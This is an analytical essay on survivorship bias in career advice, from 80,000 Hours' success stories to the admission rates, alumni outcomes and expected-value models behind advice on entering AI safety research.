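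The introduction presents three readers: Elena, who at 21 was at the White House helping to secure tens of millions for pandemic masks; Neel, who helped start a field of AI research; and Tom, who founded a fish welfare charity. They are among the more than 3,000 people, out of over 10 million readers, who have told 80,000 Hours that they changed career because of its advice. Their stories show that such careers are possible, but not what usually happens to people who take the advice. The 3,000 reports can't show that either, because people who changed career and regretted it have less reason to write in.

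80,000 Hours is in a good position to find out. It reports that its advisers speak to over a thousand people a year, before anyone knows how their careers will turn out. Contacting everyone advised in a given year five years later, including those who ignored the advice, would be more useful than any number of profiles. These follow-ups could also test changes in the advice itself. The 2017 guide recommended jobs such as consulting as a way to build broadly useful skills, but 80,000 Hours later came to think this emphasis could mislead people (*What you should know about our updated career guide*, 2023).

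The guide also includes some disappointments. Lauren Kuhns finished a psychology PhD she hadn't enjoyed and found that it didn't help much with the jobs she wanted, and Todd says he has advised a lot of people like her. These accounts are useful but have their own selection problem, because people happy with their PhD seldom ask for career advice. In the appendix, he is more even-handed about moving to a city where an industry clusters. Many people he has worked with saw their careers take off after such a move, and many others moved back. His own team went to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 and returned to London in 2019, partly because they were dissatisfied with their social lives.

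### Anonymous advice from impressive people

80,000 Hours has also published a series, *Anonymous advice* (2019), that consists entirely of successful people's opinions. It interviewed people it thought had "had impressive careers so far" and withheld their names so that they could speak freely. Anonymity makes people more candid, but it doesn't correct the bias from interviewing only successful people.

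The effect of that choice depends on the question. The topics in 80,000 Hours (2020) include common bad habits, underrated life advice and how risk-averse a talented young person should be. Successful people are a particularly poor source on risk because people whose gambles failed are mostly missing from the group, as failed firms are in Denrell's work.

In one entry, interviewees describe how they have seen talented people fail. The answers at least cover failures, and someone who has managed dozens of people may notice patterns that no one person who left could. But the accounts are second-hand, so a manager may remember that a colleague lacked focus without ever having known that the colleague was caring for a parent. Asking the colleagues themselves would be a good check. 80,000 Hours states that the quotes don't represent its views and that some contradict its own advice, so a reader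 should treat them as suggestions to investigate.

### Backup plans

An older criticism of 80,000 Hours is that it steered readers towards unusual careers that nobody can map out in advance, but mentioned backup plans only in passing and gave almost no concrete advice on making one. This matters for survivorship bias because success stories leave out what happens to people whose plans fail.

The closest thing to a reply came from a contractor who was about to join 80,000 Hours' staff. The contractor was responding to a related complaint, that it was hard to get a job at organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others. The contractor conceded that 80,000 Hours' content might have added to the problem, and argued that most people's best options were outside those organisations. That gives readers more places to apply, but still no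 plan for what to do if the applications fail.

The current guide does better. In *How to make your career plan*, Todd adopts a scheme from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Plan A is the reader's preferred route, plan B is nearby alternatives, and plan Z is a temporary fallback that pays the bills. His suggestions for plan Z include living on savings, returning to a previous job, moving in with family, and sleeping on a friend's sofa while working in a café. He also recommends setting a date to review the plan. For example, an aspiring academic could decide in advance to reconsider if they haven't published a certain number of papers by then, which makes it harder to reinterpret a poor record later.

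Todd's worked example is Megan Cansfield, who wanted to advise on international AI agreements. Her plan B was consulting or other public sector work, and her plan Z was to go back to corporate investigations, where she had experience and work tends to hold up in recessions. She got a job at the US Embassy in Beijing and later a fellowship at a leading AI policy think tank, so she never had to use plan Z. Her case shows how to write a backup plan, but an account from someone who had to use theirs would be more useful.

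The fallbacks also depend on what a person already has, such as an old job to go back to or family with room to take them in. Todd acknowledges that people with dependants need to plan more carefully, and suggests that anyone whose plan Z is unacceptable should consider changing plan A to build a safety net first. In the appendix he recommends saving enough to live on for at least six months, and ideally twelve.

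## Judging advice about entering AI safety research

AI safety research is meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. People who want to do it get advice from researchers in the field, programmes that train newcomers, and career organisations such as 80,000 Hours. The researchers all got in, and the programmes know far more about the people they admitted than about those they turned away.

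Some of the advice is encouraging. Benjamin Todd told Qureshi (2026), on the 80,000 Hours podcast, that it is "very possible" to move into operations, communications or policy roles related to AI within a couple of months, even without a background in AI. He recommends taking a crash course, asking people at target organisations what would make a strong candidate, applying widely and finishing a project to show employers. Someone about to resign from a job needs to know how often people who try this succeed.

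### What eleven researchers had in common

One widely read set of interviews covers how eleven people came to work on AI safety. They came from a variety of organisations, roles and subfields, but they weren't a random sample, and the write-up itself warns readers about survivorship bias. (One of the eleven didn't claim to be an AI safety researcher at all.)

All eleven had studied a scientific or technical subject, and most had done research as undergraduates. Three had dropped out of a PhD, and almost all the others had finished one or were working on one. Many had gone through a programme for early-career researchers. They advised newcomers to learn Python and linear algebra, read at least one paper a day, find an experienced mentor and post write-ups of their projects publicly.

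These patterns don't show what helped the eleven get in. As with the 70-hour weeks, a helpful trait would have to be more common among people who got in than among everyone who tried. A technical degree is probably almost as common among those who failed. Three of the eleven were PhD dropouts, but nobody interviewed the people who left a PhD for AI safety and found no work.

Data that include rejected applicants can test some of this advice. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months, analysed applications from five of its cohorts (MATS, 2026). A reference from an AI safety organisation predicted selection more strongly than any other type of reference. This fits the advice to find a mentor, though good researchers may simply attract good references.

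The same analysis shows how a successful applicant could give accurate but unhelpful advice. Scores on an online coding test predicted who got in, but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows' work. A fellow could truthfully say that practising for the test helped them get in, even if it did nothing for their research. The correlation may be weak partly because MATS mostly admitted people with good scores, which restricted the range.

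### Admissions and alumni

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives unusually detailed figures for summer 2026. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed the first screen and 804 reached the final stage. Mentors ranked 189 of them; 126 (5.7% of all applicants) received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. The offer rate ranged from 2.2% for people interested in compute infrastructure to 6.4% for those interested in empirical research, although applicants could choose more than one track.

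Acceptance rates also depend on which applicants are counted. In summer 2025, MATS admitted 4.3% of those who entered the first stage of its application process, but about 7% of those who completed every stage. In summer 2022, when it first held open applications, it admitted 33% of applicants.

Pivotal, another research fellowship, typically admits about 3% of applicants and says similar programmes admit 1% to 5%. SPAR, which offers part-time research projects with mentors, is easier to enter. In autumn 2025 it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Applying to more projects probably helps, because SPAR evaluates each application independently, but people who apply to more may also be better prepared. Jacob's *Lateral Workshop applications* reports that a three-day workshop for experienced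 professionals received over 700 applications and had no room for some of the top candidates.

The figures for people who get in look much better. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In 2025 it reported 80% for alumni from before 2025. The lower figure might reflect a harder job market, or just that the newest alumni have had less time to find work. At the AI company Anthropic, 25% to 50% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Pivotal names employers of its 129 alumni but gives no employment rate.

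AI Safety Camp, which is less selective than MATS, has a very different record. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned in 2024, estimated that 5% to 10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. This difference doesn't show that the camp is worse than MATS, because the two programmes admit different people and count different outcomes.

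"Working in AI safety" can also mean several things. MATS followed up people from a 2024 cohort whom it had selected twice, first for the programme and then for a funded extension. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but 33% of the group were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD, and only 6% worked at technical safety organisations. Another 17% had found no employment. Someone who needs a salary would benefit from asking for these figures separately.

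Surveys add a further problem because people who are doing well are more likely to reply. MATS received 123 responses to an alumni survey in late 2025, when it had trained more than 450 people, so at most about 27% replied. It warns that the respondents skew towards engaged and successful alumni. In the latest cohort, 94% were recorded as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company, so either the categories overlap or some answers were miscoded. MATS's number of replies is public, but *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* examined 17 programmes and found that only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

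### Why an alumni rate isn't an applicant's chance

Take an invented programme with 1,000 applicants. It admits 50, and 40 of those later work in the field, so its website can truthfully advertise an alumni employment rate of 80%. Nobody knows what happened to the other 950. If none of them reached the field, the share of applicants who did is 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. If all of them did, it is 990 out of 1,000, or 99%. In general:

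known successes ÷ applicants ≤ share who reach the field ≤ (known successes + unknown outcomes) ÷ applicants

Neither extreme is likely, but modest assumptions about the rejected applicants change the result a lot. If one in ten of them (95 people) found another way in, the share would rise to 13.5%, and most of the newcomers would be people the programme had rejected.

The same calculation gives a rough minimum for MATS. If everyone offered a place for summer 2026 accepts, and 75% of them end up in the field, as earlier alumni did, then about 4.3% of applicants will get in this way. Many of the others will get in through other programmes or by applying again.

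The share of a programme's alumni who find jobs in the field also doesn't show how much the programme helped, since the people it chose might have found jobs anyway. The organisers of one introductory alignment course reported that 123 people from its 2022 intake, or 37%, were later working roughly full-time on AI safety. Of those, 18 were already doing so when the course began. The organisers estimated that only 20 of the other 105 were in the field because of the course. That estimate relies partly on participants' survey answers and has no comparison group.

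### Applicants on either side of the admission line

A better method is to compare the last people admitted with the first people rejected. If a programme scores its applicants and admits everyone above 70, those who scored 71 and 69 are probably very similar, so a difference in their later careers is mostly due to the programme. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2024) applied this method to admission records from all 35 public universities in Texas. Students who were barely admitted were 12 percentage points more likely to earn a bachelor's degree than those barely rejected, and eventually earned 8% more.

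A fellowship could do the same by contacting both groups two years later. Say that 75% of those just above the line work in the field, compared with 55% of those just below. The gap is 20 points, far less than the 75% that would appear on the website. Some people decline their places and others get in from the waiting list, so the gap needs adjusting:

effect of taking part = gap in outcomes ÷ gap in participation

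If 90% of people above the line took part and 10% of those below it did, the effect is 20 ÷ 0.8, or 25 points.

With 60 people on each side, chance could move the 20-point gap by about 15 points, so a programme would have to pool several cohorts. The result would apply only to borderline applicants. It would also compare the programme with whatever the rejected applicants did instead, which might be another fellowship. And if alumni take jobs that the narrowly rejected applicants would have got, the programme will look useful even if it adds nobody to the field.

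According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, none of the 17 programmes has published such a comparison or any follow-up of rejected applicants. MATS looks like a good candidate for a comparison because luck probably has a large effect on who gets in. Depending on the cohort, information in the applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings. For the same reason, a rejection is weak evidence that someone can't do the work.

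Following rejected applicants would also help to test the advice they hear most. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) collected rejection letters from some 20 organisations and found that almost all of them suggested reapplying. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of the 567 returning applicants in summer 2026, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. But the figure for returning applicants leaves out those who gave up, and people who came close the first time, or had since improved, were probably more likely to come back, as MATS acknowledges.

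### When a likely failure is worth risking

A path with a low success rate can still be a good choice. 80,000 Hours argues that people who want to do good should aim high once they could cope with failing. It compares a 10% chance of saving 200 lives with a 90% chance of saving 10. The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. That is 20 lives for the long shot and 9 for the safer option, so the long shot is better even though it usually fails.

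80,000 Hours adds that a few outstanding successes often account for much of the good done in a field, that people can discover unexpected ability by trying, and that other people's caution leaves ambitious projects neglected. It doesn't apply the argument to personal life, where most people would rather have $10 million for certain than a 20% chance of $100 million, so it recommends having savings and a backup plan first.

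In that example, failure causes no loss. The table below keeps the 200 lives but adds an invented loss from failure, also measured in lives. This loss might represent the good someone would have done in the job they left.

| Chance of success | Failure costs 0 | Failure costs 5 | Failure costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 15.5 | 2 |
| 5% | 10 | 5.3 | −9 |
| 2% | 4 | −0.9 | −15.6 |
| Chance needed to match the safer option's 9 | 4.5% | 6.8% | 13.2% |

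With a 10% chance of success, the long shot is the better choice unless failure does a lot of harm. At 5%, it is better only if failure does almost none. The invented programme's 4% minimum would be too low even then, while 13.5% would be enough in every column. The case for aiming high therefore depends on the success rate, which is unknown.

People also tend to misjudge that figure. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which over 75% of top-level American college basketball players expected to play professionally, though only about 2% do. It still thinks underconfidence is the greater danger among people trying to do good, but describes this as an impression.

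Its own example of ambition was Sam Bankman-Fried, a reader who had become a billionaire and pledged his wealth to solving global problems. His cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud the following year. His story had looked like evidence for aiming high because the losses weren't yet known.

An argument published in 2025 holds that advice to switch into AI safety is miscalibrated, above all for people in mid-career. Its model follows Alice, an invented software engineer in her thirties who donates about 10% of her income and has saved enough to spend six months looking for a safety job. Ignoring some detail about how she discounts the future, she breaks even when:

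chance of success per application = cost per application ÷ value of getting the job

If, to use invented figures again, the search costs her $4,000 per application and she values the job at $160,000, counting both her own interests and the good she would do, she needs a 2.5% chance of an offer each time to break even. At that rate, 12 applications would give her a 26% chance of at least one offer. The search can therefore be reasonable for her even though it would fail about three times in four.

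That calculation assumes that the outcomes of the applications are independent, and the argument includes the caveat that this is optimistic. If one in ten people like Alice has a 25% chance per application and the rest have none, the average is still 2.5%, but only about 10% of the whole group will get an offer from 12 applications. Several early rejections should therefore lower her estimate of her chances on the remaining applications.

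Alice's best choice may not be best for the field. If she gets the job, someone else doesn't, and she adds only the difference between her work and theirs. If she fails, the causes she supports have lost her donations for the months she spent trying. In the model's worked example, the field gains from another applicant only while that person's expected contribution exceeds $18,000 a year, but Alice has reason to keep applying until it falls below $690. Where a few applicants are vastly better than the rest, the field would do best with about 11,600 applicants, but more than 178,000 would have reason to apply.

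Those totals are not reliable as literal figures, because the model assumes a fixed number of jobs and employers who always recognise the best candidate. The second assumption fits poorly with how little MATS could predict from applications. The results also depend heavily on how unequal applicants' abilities are, which nobody has measured. A large pool mostly wastes people's time if abilities are fairly similar, but a few exceptional people could justify a very wide search.

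The more modest claim holds up: without success rates and some idea of the competition, neither Alice nor her advisers can tell whether she should try. 80,000 Hours' argument doesn't rebut this, because it assumes that the chance of success and the benefit are known. The two sides agree on much in practice. Both favour limiting what people lose if they fail, and the 2025 argument recommends applying for a few roles before leaving a job. Its concerns apply less to students, who usually give up less. It also calls for employers to publish admission figures for each stage, as MATS has since done for its fellowship.

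### Accounts from people who struggled to get in

*An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes an attempt to move into AI policy, a neighbouring field. The writer, a philosophy graduate in Canada with five years' experience as a software developer, chose a master's degree because many people in interesting policy jobs had completed it. This was a reasonable way to choose, but it relied on the example of people who had succeeded. The writer received scholarships and completed a government internship, then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy. The writer got no interviews and stopped a year after the internship.

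People who seemed likely to know had called the writer "super-qualified". Such praise is easy to give, so an invitation to interview would have been much better evidence. The writer blames a shortage of jobs in Canada and a lack of direct policy experience, and tells readers to base their decision on a good survey of people who have tried rather than on this one case.

yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, had a better outcome after a strange start. An application to MATS took 22 hours and brought no offer. SPAR rejected yeedrag from every project, but two mentors who had held interviews got in touch, surprised at the result. It turned out that there had been a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and yeedrag got a place. Another applicant might have taken the same email as a verdict on their ability.

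These accounts are also selected. Both writers had the time and confidence to describe their rejections in public, and one of them was accepted somewhere. Other people don't yet know how their attempts will turn out. *I got into AI at the worst time possible* describes alternating between temporary work and final interviews at large AI companies, without being able to tell whether persistence is wise or is leading to permanent unemployment.

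### Whether the old routes still work in 2026

One of the eleven interviewees left a start-up in 2018, attended a summer fellowship and had a grant for independent research by that autumn. Others entered the field through the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which closed in 2024. Newcomers now face far more competition. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows completed applications rising from 878 to 2,210 over three cohorts.

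Employers have also become very selective. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many organisations lacked senior people to supervise juniors, so they looked for recruits who could work with little help. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a researcher they knew. A fellowship provides both, whereas someone who studies alone may have neither. The eleven researchers' advice to find a mentor has therefore probably become more important.

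Their advice on technical skills may be losing value. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that their work had "completely changed" within three years, as AI agents began to build whole software features. Experienced engineers benefited most, because they could spot bad code that juniors accepted. Organisations still wanted people who could run experiments quickly, but expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. They also expected skill at choosing research questions to matter more.

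These were the views of people who hire, and MATS hasn't formally checked how well its similar 2024 report held up. The change could also come sooner. In May 2026 Todd cited an estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic of a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. Someone who starts a five-year PhD in 2026, as several of the eleven might have advised, would finish in 2031. It would be sensible to ask a few organisations, before copying that route, how their most recent junior recruits got in and what those recruits now do that an AI system can't.
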